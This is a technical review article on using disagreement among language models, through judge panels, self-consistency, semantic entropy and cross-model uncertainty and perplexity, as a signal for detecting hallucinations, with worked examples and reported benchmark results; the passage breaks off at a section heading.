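# Disagreement between language models as a signal of hallucination in evaluation

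## Hallucination, model judges and what disagreement means

A *hallucination* is fluent output from a language model that is false or that the given source does not support. An *unsupported claim* is a single statement that neither the source text nor reliable evidence backs. Human reviewers can check only a fraction of what models write, so evaluation teams often put the same question to several models, or have several models judge the same claim, and treat disagreement as a warning.

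A user might ask a model to summarize a company's annual report, and the model might write that the company opened its Lyon factory in March 2019. The report has a paragraph on the factory but gives no opening date. A second model could expose the invented date in three ways. An evaluator could give it the same report and ask when the factory opened. If it answers 2016, or answers that the report gives no date, the two models' answers conflict. The evaluator could instead give it both the summary and the report and ask whether the report supports each sentence. The second model is then a *verifier* and the first is the *generator*. Or the second model could be one of five that each score the sentence from 1 to 5 for support, and it could give a 1 when the other four give a 5.

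Disagreement alone proves little in any of these cases. If one model gives 2016 as the year a factory opened and another gives 2019, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which, and both may be. Agreement proves even less, because two models can give the same false date. Whether disagreement is a useful warning depends on how often it accompanies errors and how often it occurs without them.

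### Support in a source and truth in the world

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) quotes the older definition of hallucination as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source, and notes that the term now covers many failures of both faithfulness and factuality. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes the two. Output that is inconsistent with a given source is a faithfulness hallucination, even if it happens to be correct, while a claim that contradicts real-world knowledge is a factuality hallucination, whatever the input was.

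Suppose the Lyon factory did open in March 2019 and the model picked up the date from news coverage in its training data. The sentence giving that date is then true but has no support in the report. A summary can also be faithful to the report and false, as when it copies a misprinted sales figure. A judge that compares the summary with the report and a judge that relies on its training will disagree about both sentences, though neither has made a mistake by its own standard. For disagreement to point to errors, an evaluator has to give every judge the same standard and the same documents.

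Some authors define hallucination more narrowly. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses "hallucination" only for a mismatch between a response and the evidence the model was supposed to use. It treats truth in the world as a separate matter that needs an outside authority. The broad sense is still common and has the advantage of covering what a user of the summary cares about.

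A model can be good at staying within a supplied document and bad at recalling facts, or the reverse. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models in late 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on long answers that had to stay within a supplied document and about 31% on short factual questions that it had to answer from memory. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on the long answers and 57% on the memory questions. The team deliberately made the memory questions hard by keeping only those that five open-weight models had all failed. The low scores on them are therefore a poor guide to performance on everyday questions, and the change in which model did better is more informative.

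### From one judge to a panel

A *judge* is a language model that an evaluator prompts to score or label another model's output. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways of using one. In single-point scoring, the judge rates one output on its own. In reference-based scoring, the evaluator also supplies the correct answer. In pairwise scoring, the judge picks the better of two outputs. An evaluator looking for unknown hallucinations usually has no correct answer to supply, although a source document can partly substitute for one.

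Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, built judges for responses that must be based on a supplied document. Their judges pass a response only if every informative claim in it is grounded in the prompt, so one invented date is enough to fail a long summary. The team tried seven prompt templates on each of three judge models and compared the verdicts with human judgements of about 400 responses. GPT-4o passed 98% of the ungrounded responses with one template and 32% with another. A disagreement between two judges may therefore come largely from their instructions rather than from the claim.

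A *panel* is several judges that score the same item separately. Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere proposed replacing the single large judge, which in early 2024 was usually GPT-4, with a panel. A large judge was expensive, and judges tended to favour output from their own model. Their panel used three smaller models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It returned the majority verdict for right-or-wrong questions and the average for scores from 1 to 5.

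To compare judges with human annotators, Verga and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, so a score of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, GPT-4 scored 0.627 and the panel 0.763. On the trivia set TriviaQA, they scored 0.841 and 0.906. On HotpotQA, they scored 0.830 and 0.867, but Haiku alone did slightly better, at 0.873. The panel cost between an eighth and a seventh as much as GPT-4.

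These results support the panel less strongly than they seem. A good part of GPT-4's deficit came from its prompt, since an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The judges were also given the correct answer in all of these tests, which made the task closer to matching two strings than to detecting a hallucination.

Pooling votes also discards the information that a disagreement filter needs. Votes of 3–0 and 2–1 give the same verdict, but someone looking for hallucinations may care most about the 2–1. *Dispersion* is how far apart the panel's scores on an item are, measured for example by standard deviation. An *outlier* is a score far from the rest, and a *lone flag* is a warning that exactly one judge raises. A panel can be worthless for its original purpose while its disagreements are still informative. Cheng and colleagues, for instance,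 dropped the mixed panel for their memory questions because Gemini 2.5 Pro alone ranked the tested models in the same order as a mix of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4. But judges can disagree about many individual answers without changing a ranking over some two thousand questions, and a hallucination warning concerns individual answers.

### Disagreement inside a single model

Researchers used disagreement as evidence of error within single models before they used it across panels. A model chooses each word with some randomness, so it can give different answers to the same question. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled forty lines of reasoning per question and kept the most frequent final answer. They guessed that correct lines of reasoning would agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones. The method, called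 *self-consistency*, raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The term now also means how often a model gives the same answer across repeated samples.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) turned this idea into a hallucination detector called *SelfCheckGPT*. They had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages about people and other topics, then drew twenty more passages on each topic. In the best version of the method, ChatGPT judges whether each of the twenty samples supports a given sentence in the original passage. A yes counts as 0 and a no as 1, and the average is the sentence's warning score. An invented birth year would tend to change from sample to sample, giving its sentence a high score. Ranking sentences by this score gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 93.4 for inaccurate sentences, against 73.0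 for random ranking. The baseline is high because annotators found 73% of the sentences at least partly inaccurate, a rate specific to GPT-3 and its time.

Wording is a nuisance for any such comparison, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as strings. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with it by grouping answers by meaning. They sampled ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same cluster if each implied the other. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy over the clusters:

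SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of cluster c, which one can estimate by the share of samples that fall into it. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0. A split of eight to two gives 0.50 with natural logarithms, and a split of five to five gives 0.69.

A detector of this kind gives each answer a warning score. The usual measure of how well these scores separate wrong answers from right ones is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC depends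 only on the order of the scores, and it doesn't show what score should trigger a warning or how many of the warnings would be false.

Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 across thirty combinations of task and model, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one failure, LLaMA 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The clustering treated these as different meanings, so the method flagged a correct answer. Results were weaker on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, where *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) measured an AUROC of 0.638 for agreement among five samples. In the same tests, semantic entropy gave higher warning scores to correct answers than to incorrect ones.

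All these methods miss errors that a model repeats consistently. If a model gives the false date "March 2019" in ten samples out of ten, the entropy is 0, the same as for a correct date repeated ten times. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, their term for errors that change arbitrarily from run to run, and they exclude errors that a model has learned from its training data. A wrong answer that a model gives with high probability, or repeats across samples, is a *confident error*.

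In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew fifteen samples per question and separated the errors where every sample had the same wrong meaning as the model's default answer from those where the samples varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated errors, against 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying ones. This result is nearly true by construction, because semantic entropy measures only variation in meaning and the repeated errors were selected for having none. A less obvious finding is that in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the varying errors became rarer with size while the repeated ones stayed level or increased slightly.

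The same experiments give a reason to use a second model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6%. This result comes from one pair of models from 2024, and the Llama model is five times the size of the Qwen model.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows how much a panel could gain if its members did fail on different questions. It assumes that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that the voters err independently. The probability of a correct majority then rises with each pair of voters added to an odd-sized jury, and approaches certainty as the jury grows.

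For a worked case, let nine judges each be right 68% of the time. (That is roughly the average accuracy of the nine models in Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, though their main task had three possible labels.) The majority is right if at least five of the nine are:

P = Σ C(9,k) · 0.68^k · 0.32^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9

The sum is about 0.87. Three such judges would reach 76% and five would reach 81%.

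The same arithmetic shows why disagreement could serve as a warning. Here is how often each split would occur among the nine, and how often the majority would then be right:

| Vote | Share of questions | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 3% | 99.9% |
| 8–1 | 13% | 99.5% |
| 7–2 | 25% | 98% |
| 6–3 | 30% | 91% |
| 5–4 | 28% | 68% |

A 5–4 vote is no more informative than a single judge's verdict, so it makes sense to send such items to a human. If all nine judges are equally good, a lone dissenter hardly matters. A lone flag deserves serious attention only if the dissenting judge detects something the other eight miss, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

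The theorem requires *conditional independence*, which means that, given the true label, one judge's error doesn't change the probability that another judge errs. If the Lyon date is in fact unsupported, the second judge must have a 32% chance of passing it whether or not the first judge passed it. Competent judges will often agree because they respond to the same facts, and this doesn't violate the condition.

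Uneven difficulty is enough to break the condition, even if the judges share no training data or misconceptions. Suppose each judge is right 96% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, for an average of 68%, and the judges err independently within each half. If one judge errs, the question is probably hard, so the chance that a second judge also errs rises from 32% to about 57%. A majority vote of nine judges is almost always right on the easy half but right only 27% of the time on the hard half. Its overall accuracy is 63%, lower than a single judge's. Kohli therefore compared real judges with simulated ones that err independently given both the label and the difficulty of the item, and found that the real judges' errors were strongly correlated even after accounting for difficulty.

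## The case for comparing several models' answers

Condorcet's voters choose between two answers, so any two who are wrong must agree, but models answering an open question can be wrong in many ways. If two models each make up an opening date for the Lyon factory, they will probably give different dates, whereas two models that answer correctly will give the same one. Correct answers therefore agree more often than wrong ones, as long as the models don't make the same mistakes.

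Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions and err independently, and every question has ten equally tempting wrong answers. Both models are right 49% of the time, and they give the same wrong answer 0.9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1). An answer they agree on is therefore right 98% of the time. When they disagree, each is right only 42% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, the same two models would agree on the wrong answer 9% of the time, so an answer they agreed on would be right only 84% of the time.

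A second model also exposes a confident error whenever it gives a different answer. In Tan and colleagues' comparison of two models, the second rarely repeated errors that the first made consistently. The weak point is the assumption that models make errors independently, since models that learned from the same false web page may all repeat its claim.

In *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 answered in all three samples that 3691 is not a prime number, claiming each time that 7 divides it. The number is prime, as a second model correctly answered, and so did GPT-3.5 when Zhang and colleagues reworded the question. Their method generates ten rewordings of a question, puts them to one or both models, and measures how often the new answers conflict with the original one. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, repeated sampling from GPT-3.5 detected hallucinations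 with an AUROC of 0.742. The AUROC was 0.813 using GPT-3.5's answers to the rewordings and 0.880 using answers from Guanaco-33B, an open model from 2023.

The second model must be able to answer questions on the subject, though. On Natural Questions, Guanaco's answers were less useful for detecting hallucinations than GPT-3.5's own answers to reworded questions (0.727 against 0.772). Comparison with Guanaco's answers caught only 46% of 500 false answers about where US senators had studied, because Guanaco refused to answer many of the questions, while rewording alone caught 97%.

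*CrossCheckGPT* (2024) rests on the same premise, that independent systems are unlikely to generate the same hallucinated content, but uses it to rank models. Ten open models wrote biographies, and a judge checked each sentence against passages that eight of the models had written about the same person. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.77 with an overall ranking from ten hallucination benchmarks, compared with 0.66 for SelfCheckGPT. When the eight models instead looked for errors in the sentences directly, without writing passages, the correlation was 0.57. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each, and a method that ranks models well may not reliably flag errors in single sentences.

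### Disagreement within and between models

The most thorough test of the idea comes from Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They measure how much a model's answers vary among themselves, and how far they lie from other models' answers. Variation within the model is *aleatoric uncertainty*:

AU = 1 − (1/n²) Σ s(r_k, r_j)

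Here r_1 to r_n are n answers from the model under evaluation, the sum runs over all pairs of them, and s is the similarity of two answers, with 1 for identical meaning. Hamidieh and colleagues compute s by turning each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and taking the cosine of the angle between two vectors. *Total uncertainty* compares the model's answers with those of m models:

TU = 1 − (1/m) Σ_i (1/n²) Σ s(r_k, q_j^(i))

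where q_j^(i) is the j-th answer from model i. The difference is *epistemic uncertainty*, which stands for doubt about whether this was the right model to ask:

EU = TU − AU

Total uncertainty is the average distance between the model's answers and the other models' answers. Hamidieh and colleagues present it as a sum of two parts, but one of them, aleatoric uncertainty, cancels out.

A real question shows how the numbers behave. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, asked two models who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". The correct answer is Chris Rea. Llama 3 70B named Elkie Brooks in nine samples and Chris Rea in one. Mixtral 8x7B named Chris Rea in all ten. Let s be 1 if two answers name the same singer and 0 otherwise. Of the 100 ordered pairs of Llama answers, 81 match on Brooks and one matches on Rea, so

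AU = 1 − 82/100 = 0.18

This is low, and a filter based on self-consistency would probably let the answer through. Of the 100 pairs that combine a Llama answer with a Mixtral answer, only ten match:

TU = 1 − 10/100 = 0.90
EU = 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72

When Xue and colleagues used a small language model to estimate whether one answer implies another, they got almost the same values, 0.183 within Llama and 0.922 between the models.

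However, the distance between two models is the same whichever one is being evaluated. If it is Mixtral, AU is 0 and TU is again 0.90. TU therefore flags Mixtral's correct answer as strongly as Llama's false one, and Mixtral's EU is even higher. Identifying the faulty answer usually takes more than two models. If three others also named Chris Rea every time, Llama's average distance from the other four would stay at 0.90, while Mixtral's would fall to 0.90/4, or about 0.23.

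### Results on ten tasks

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. To keep the number of samples equal, AU used ten answers from one model and TU used two from each of the five. The tasks included factual questions, school mathematics, translation from German and one-sentence news summaries, with 100 prompts per task. Llama 3 70B judged each answer against a reference answer, and humans disagreed with its judgments on fewer than 6% of the 100 samples they checked.

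These are the AUROC values for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the five models:

| Task | Within one model (AU) | Between models (EU) | Total (TU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WMT16 (translation) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
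| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| QASPER (questions on papers) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The translation row averages the values for the individual models. Another table in the same paper lists AU and TU on translation as 0.32 and 0.38, values that don't fit the rest of the results.

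The total beat AU on every task, raising the average AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on CoQA. The HotpotQA gain is better supported, because the models made about 183 errors in 500 answers and the AUROC rose for all five. On CoQA, the models were right at least 93% of the time and made only about 23 errors in total. Half of the average gain there comes from Mistral, whose AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.82 with only five wrong answers to detect.

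Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For GPT-4o, TU had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for AU. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, TU had an AUROC of 0.58, which is better than AU's 0.53 but not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Taking more samples from a single model was less effective than comparing several models. On TriviaQA, twenty samples from Mistral gave an AUROC of 0.76, while one sample from each of the five models gave 0.87. The pattern was the same for the other four models. Hamidieh and colleagues also tried replacing the other models with copies of the evaluated model with random noise added to their weights. This sometimes helped, but less than using models from other developers, so most of the benefit seems to come from differences between the models. Adding one model was enough to beat AU, and the largest further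 improvement usually came from adding a third.

An evaluator may care more about how accurate the remaining answers are after the most uncertain ones are discarded. The five models averaged 63% accuracy on HotpotQA. Discarding the fifth of answers with the highest AU raises accuracy on the rest to 66.2%, and using TU instead raises it to 69.2%. Out of 100 answers, about 37 are wrong. The 20 discarded answers would include about 12 of those errors with TU, 10 with AU and 7 with a random choice, so about 25 errors would remain even with TU.

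For some models, the comparison made errors harder to detect. Llama 3.1 was the most accurate of the five at mathematics, with 69% of its answers right, but the comparison lowered its AUROC there from 0.73 to 0.63. Hamidieh and colleagues suspect that in such cases the less reliable models contradict a better one that is right. This is the same problem as with Mixtral, but with several weaker models instead of one. Weaker models don't always have this effect, since TU still beat AU on TriviaQA when Hamidieh and colleagues used the small models to check Qwen2.5-32B.

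### One right answer or many

Hamidieh and colleagues found that the comparison works better where models differ less in what they know. They used two measures of how the models' successes overlap. *Redundancy* is the number of questions that two models both answer correctly, divided by the number that at least one of them answers correctly, averaged over all pairs of models. *Complementarity* is the accuracy of always picking a right answer when any model gives one, minus the accuracy of the best single model.

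Suppose that, out of ten questions, model A gets 1 to 8 right and model B gets 1 to 7 and 9 right. Both are right on seven of the nine questions that at least one of them gets right, so redundancy is 0.78. A selector that always chose the right answer when either model gave it would get nine right. Each model alone gets eight, so complementarity is one question in ten, or 0.1.

Across the tasks, the AUROC of EU had a correlation of +0.72 with redundancy and −0.72 with complementarity. Hamidieh and colleagues explain this by two causes of disagreement. Models may guess differently because they don't know the answer, which is the kind of disagreement an evaluator wants to detect, or they may choose different answers because many are acceptable. High complementarity also weakens the signal, because a model that is right about its own speciality is contradicted by others that are wrong. The signal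 is clearest when questions have one right answer and most of the models know the answers to easy questions but guess differently on hard ones.

News summaries are difficult to compare because two good summaries of an article can select different facts, and EU by itself was barely better than chance on XSum. EU did well on translations, which can also differ in wording, probably because two translations of a sentence have to express the same content and a good similarity measure is little affected by wording. The labels may also partly explain the poor result on XSum. The judge counted a summary as correct only if it matched the reference summary very closely, and just 12% to 48% of summaries passed. Many of those marked wrong may have been faithful to the article.

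There are two reasons to be cautious about these correlations. First, redundancy is high on any easy task, because two models that are each right on 95 of 100 questions must share at least 90 right answers. With so few tasks, it is hard to tell whether EU needs questions with a single right answer or just accurate models. HotpotQA is some evidence for the first explanation, since the models got only 58% to 71% of its questions right and EU still reached 0.65. Second, EU subtracts the variation within the model from the total. That variation is itself a useful warning, so a low AUROC for EU understates what the other models contribute. On XSum the total reached 0.71, compared with 0.60 for AU. An evaluator who wants to find errors should therefore use the total.

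### Which answers to check

Asking a second model about every question can take a lot of compute. If the model under evaluation has 7 billion parameters and the verifier has 70 billion, the verifier's samples take about ten times as much compute as the original ones. Xue and colleagues looked for a way to call the verifier less often.

The researchers first asked whether an evaluator could avoid the verifier by making better use of self-consistency. They trained a neural network to predict errors from the table of similarities among ten samples from one model. The best existing formulas did almost as well as this network, which suggests that they already extract nearly all the useful information in the table, though a different network might find more. Adding the similarities with a second model's answers clearly raised the estimated limit on performance, sometimes even when the second model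 was the weaker one.

Their two-stage method uses the same two quantities as in the Chris Rea example:

1. Draw ten answers from the model and compute the disagreement among them.
2. If it is below a threshold t₁, accept the answer. If it is above a higher threshold t*, flag the answer as a hallucination.
3. If it lies between the two, draw ten answers from the verifier and compute the disagreement between the models. Flag the answer if this exceeds a third threshold, t₂.

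An evaluator decides what share of questions may go to the verifier and sets the thresholds using a few hundred questions with known answers. Xue and colleagues tried this on three sets of factual questions with twenty pairs of models from 2023 and 2024. Using Llama 3 70B as the verifier raised the AUROC by at most about 0.10 on TriviaQA and SQuAD and 0.07 on Natural Questions. The method kept 70% of this gain with 40% to 49% of the verifier calls, but keeping 95% took 72% to 87% of them, a modest reduction. With a weak verifier, checking only some of the questions worked better than checking all of them.

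Hamidieh and colleagues object that this rule skips the answers for which a second model is most useful. They pooled their ten tasks and divided the answers into three equal groups by AU. Among the most self-consistent answers, the wrong ones had higher EU than the right ones, and this difference shrank in the other two groups. The difference remained among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU. On the Chris Rea question, Llama's disagreement with itself was 0.183, so with t₁ set at 0.2 the two-stage method would accept the answer "Elkie Brooks" without consulting Mixtral.

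The two findings are compatible. Highly self-consistent answers are mostly right, so checking them finds few errors per call. If 5% of them are wrong, the verifier answers twenty questions for each error it could expose. Hamidieh and colleagues show that a second model can pick out errors in this group, but when verifier calls are limited, checking other answers may still find more errors. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would give both rules the same number of verifier calls and count the errors each one finds.

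The two-stage method could also address the objection, because t₁ does not have to be high. If t₁ is zero, the most self-consistent answers go to the verifier, and the savings come from skipping it for the answers that vary most, which the method flags anyway. This setting seems better when missing an error would do serious harm, because catching a confident error requires the second model.

### Finding the disputed sentence

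A single score for a whole answer is of limited use when the answer is a long text, since a reviewer needs to know which sentence to check. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, built a system called Finch-Zk for this purpose at Amazon Web Services. "Zero-knowledge" means that it consults no database or search engine. It works as follows:

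1. It prepares seven versions of the prompt, including the original, a paraphrase and a version that splits the question into parts.
2. It puts these in rotation to four models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1) until it has ten alternative responses.
3. It splits the original response into sentences. A judge, Claude 3 Haiku, compares each sentence with each alternative response and labels it accurate, contradicted or neutral. Neutral means that the alternative has too little on the point.
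4. It averages the labels for each sentence, counting accurate as 0, neutral as 0.5 and contradicted as 1. The weights are 2, 1 and 4 respectively, so contradictions count most.
5. It marks a sentence as contradicted if the average is at least 0.67 and as accurate if it is at most 0.33. One contradicted sentence is enough to fail the whole response.

If six alternatives contradict a sentence and four support it, the score is 24/(24 + 8) = 0.75, and the response fails. If only one contradicts it and nine support it, the score is 4/(4 + 18) = 0.18, and the sentence passes. If none mentions the detail, the score is 0.5, which matters for invented details. For example, if ten other summaries of the annual report leave out the opening date of the Lyon factory, the false date gets a neutral label, and the summary can still pass.

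In an example from Goel and colleagues, a model wrote a passage about the computer scientist Leslie Lamport that said his doctorate was from Berkeley. Finch-Zk accepted ten of the eleven sentences, flagged the one about the doctorate, and gave the university as Brandeis. This required other models to mention the doctorate, as most biographies would.

Finch-Zk was less precise on a larger test, FELM, a set of 847 ChatGPT responses in which human annotators labelled each sentence as correct or not. It marked 53% of the wrong sentences as contradicted, and 46% of the sentences it marked were wrong. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two percentages, was 49.2. An improved version of SelfCheckGPT scored 46.8, and GPT-4 scored 35.4 when it judged the sentences without reference material and 48.3 with retrieved documents. For whole responses, Finch-Zk's F1 was 65.1, against 62.0 for SelfCheckGPT.

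When Goel and colleagues took all ten alternatives from Claude 4 Sonnet instead of from four models, F1 fell only from 49.2 to 48.5 for sentences and from 65.1 to 62.0 for responses. But ChatGPT had written the responses, so even this single-source version compared one model with another, as did their version of SelfCheckGPT. The test therefore shows that four other models are slightly better than one strong one, but it doesn't measure the effect of moving from self-consistency to a second model, which is what the argument is about.

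Their error-correction experiment, in which Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the original answers, is a better test of that step. Finch-Zk rewrites the disputed sentences and then revises the whole response in light of the alternatives. On GPQA-diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, this raised Claude's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8% when the alternatives came from four models, but didn't raise it when they came from Claude alone. The difference is eight questions, and with three alternatives instead of ten, accuracy fell to 69.7%, below the score with no correction, so chance could account for a good part of the difference. These 2025 models are the newest in any of the experiments described here.

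The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of models to compare. Replacing Claude 3 Haiku with Llama 4 Scout as the judge raised the F1 for responses from 65.1 to 76.3, more than three times the gain from using four models. Detection with ten alternatives costs about 36 times as much as generating the original answer, or about 40 times as much with correction included. Using three alternatives and a judge that handles all sentences at once reduces the cost of detection to about eight times that of the original answer.

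Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, tried to mark individual false words, rather than whole sentences, in answers in ten languages. They aligned each word with its counterpart in alternative answers and marked it if the match was poor. They then measured the overlap with human markings, where 100% is a perfect match. The average overlap was 40.9% when the alternatives came from the model that had written the answer, and 46.9% when they came from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. Comparing different models' answers again worked better, but the overlap was higher still, at 51.7%, when they gave GPT-4o-mini the answer and asked it to mark the errors.

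## The case for a second model as reader

An evaluator can measure a verifier's disagreement with an answer without having the verifier write its own. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. If the evaluator gives the verifier a question followed by the generator's answer, the verifier computes these probabilities at every position in the answer. Low probabilities for the answer's tokens are a sign of disagreement. Because these tokens already exist, the verifier can process them all in one pass, which is much faster than writing text one token at a time.

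Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, derive two warning scores from this single reading. Neither needs training or labelled answers. *Cross-model perplexity* is

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_v(y_t | x, y_<t))

Here x is the question, y_1 to y_T are the tokens of the generator's answer, and p_v is the probability that the verifier gives each token after reading the question and the earlier tokens. CMP is 1 if the verifier was certain of every token, and it rises as the probabilities fall. *Cross-model entropy* is the verifier's average uncertainty at the same positions:

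CME = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_w p_v(w | x, y_<t) log p_v(w | x, y_<t)

where w runs over the verifier's whole vocabulary.

Suppose a generator outputs that the Lyon factory opened in "March 2019", using the three tokens "March", "20" and "19". One verifier is confident of a different date and puts 90% on "June" for the first token and 90% on "16" for the third. Another is very uncertain and spreads its probability evenly over the twelve months for the first token and over ten possible year endings for the third. For the second token, both verifiers put 80% on "20" and 20% on "19".

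| Token | Confident verifier: probability | Entropy | Unsure verifier: probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.083 | 2.48 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

For the confident verifier, CMP is (0.10 × 0.80 × 0.10)^(−1/3) = 5.0. For the unsure one it is 5.3, so CMP barely distinguishes a verifier that favors a different answer from one that favors none. CME is 0.38 for the confident verifier and 1.76 for the unsure one, so it gives a weaker warning when the verifier contradicts the generator. CME therefore measures the verifier's uncertainty about the question more than its disagreement with the generator.

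Gorbett and Jana tested the scores on seven open models: Gemma 3 270M, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B, Llama 3 1B and 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, CMP had a mean AUROC of 0.73 over fifteen model pairs, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the generator's own probabilities. The largest gain was for OLMo, whose own entropy was no better than chance (0.503) because it was as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. When Qwen-7B read OLMo's answers, CMP's AUROC was 0.896.

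The gains were smaller elsewhere. On GSM8K, both scores averaged 0.62 and the generator's entropy averaged 0.58. On TriviaQA with supporting passages, CME averaged 0.74, the generator's entropy 0.73 and CMP only 0.66. Without the passages, the generator's entropy did best, at 0.78, compared with 0.75 for CMP and 0.74 for CME. Gorbett and Jana claim in their summary that both scores beat the generator's own uncertainty across the benchmarks, which overstates the TriviaQA results.

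### Reading, asking and answering

An evaluator could also ask the verifier whether the answer is right, and use the probability it gives to "Yes". Or the verifier could write its own answer for comparison. Gorbett and Jana compared these options on the pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five percentage points. The table gives the mean AUROC:

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passages | TriviaQA without passages | GSM8K | Extra work |
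|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the verifier | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 | One reading |
| CME | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 | One reading |
| CMP | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 | One reading |
| Verifier's own answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 | One written answer |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 | Ten answers from the generator |

On MMLU, reading and answering are almost the same operation, because the answer is a single letter and the verifier's probability for "B" is the one it would use to choose its own letter. The two methods therefore require about the same compute, and their results are nearly equal.

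On GSM8K, the verifier has to write up to 256 tokens to solve the problem itself, but this raises the AUROC to 0.898, from 0.623 for CMP. One reason may be that CMP measures each token's probability given the generator's earlier tokens. If the generator makes a mistake in the second step and calculates correctly from there, the remaining steps and the wrong result follow from what the verifier has just read. A verifier that solves the problem itself doesn't read the faulty working. Scoring only the final number with CMP lowered the mean AUROC over eight pairs from 0.663 to 0.618.

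Asking the verifier was nearly useless on three of the four tests. The 0.60 on GSM8K is also doubtful, because a second experiment in the same paper gave 0.463 on eight of the same pairs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. But these were small models answering a bare yes-or-no question. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model given wrong answers it had not written replaced 99% of those that belonged to another question, 93% of the clearly wrong ones, and 75% of those that were plausible, as hallucinations tend to be.

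A second model also did better than self-checking in a more elaborate procedure with a newer model. *PROVE* (2026) uses structured checks to find errors in answers to questions about medical images. With GPT-5.4 as the verifier, its AUROC was 0.821, compared with 0.726 when models checked their own answers. Part of that gain probably reflects GPT-5.4's ability rather than its being a different model, because it scored 0.801 on its own answers while the other models scored 0.642 to 0.648 on theirs.

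### Unexpected wording

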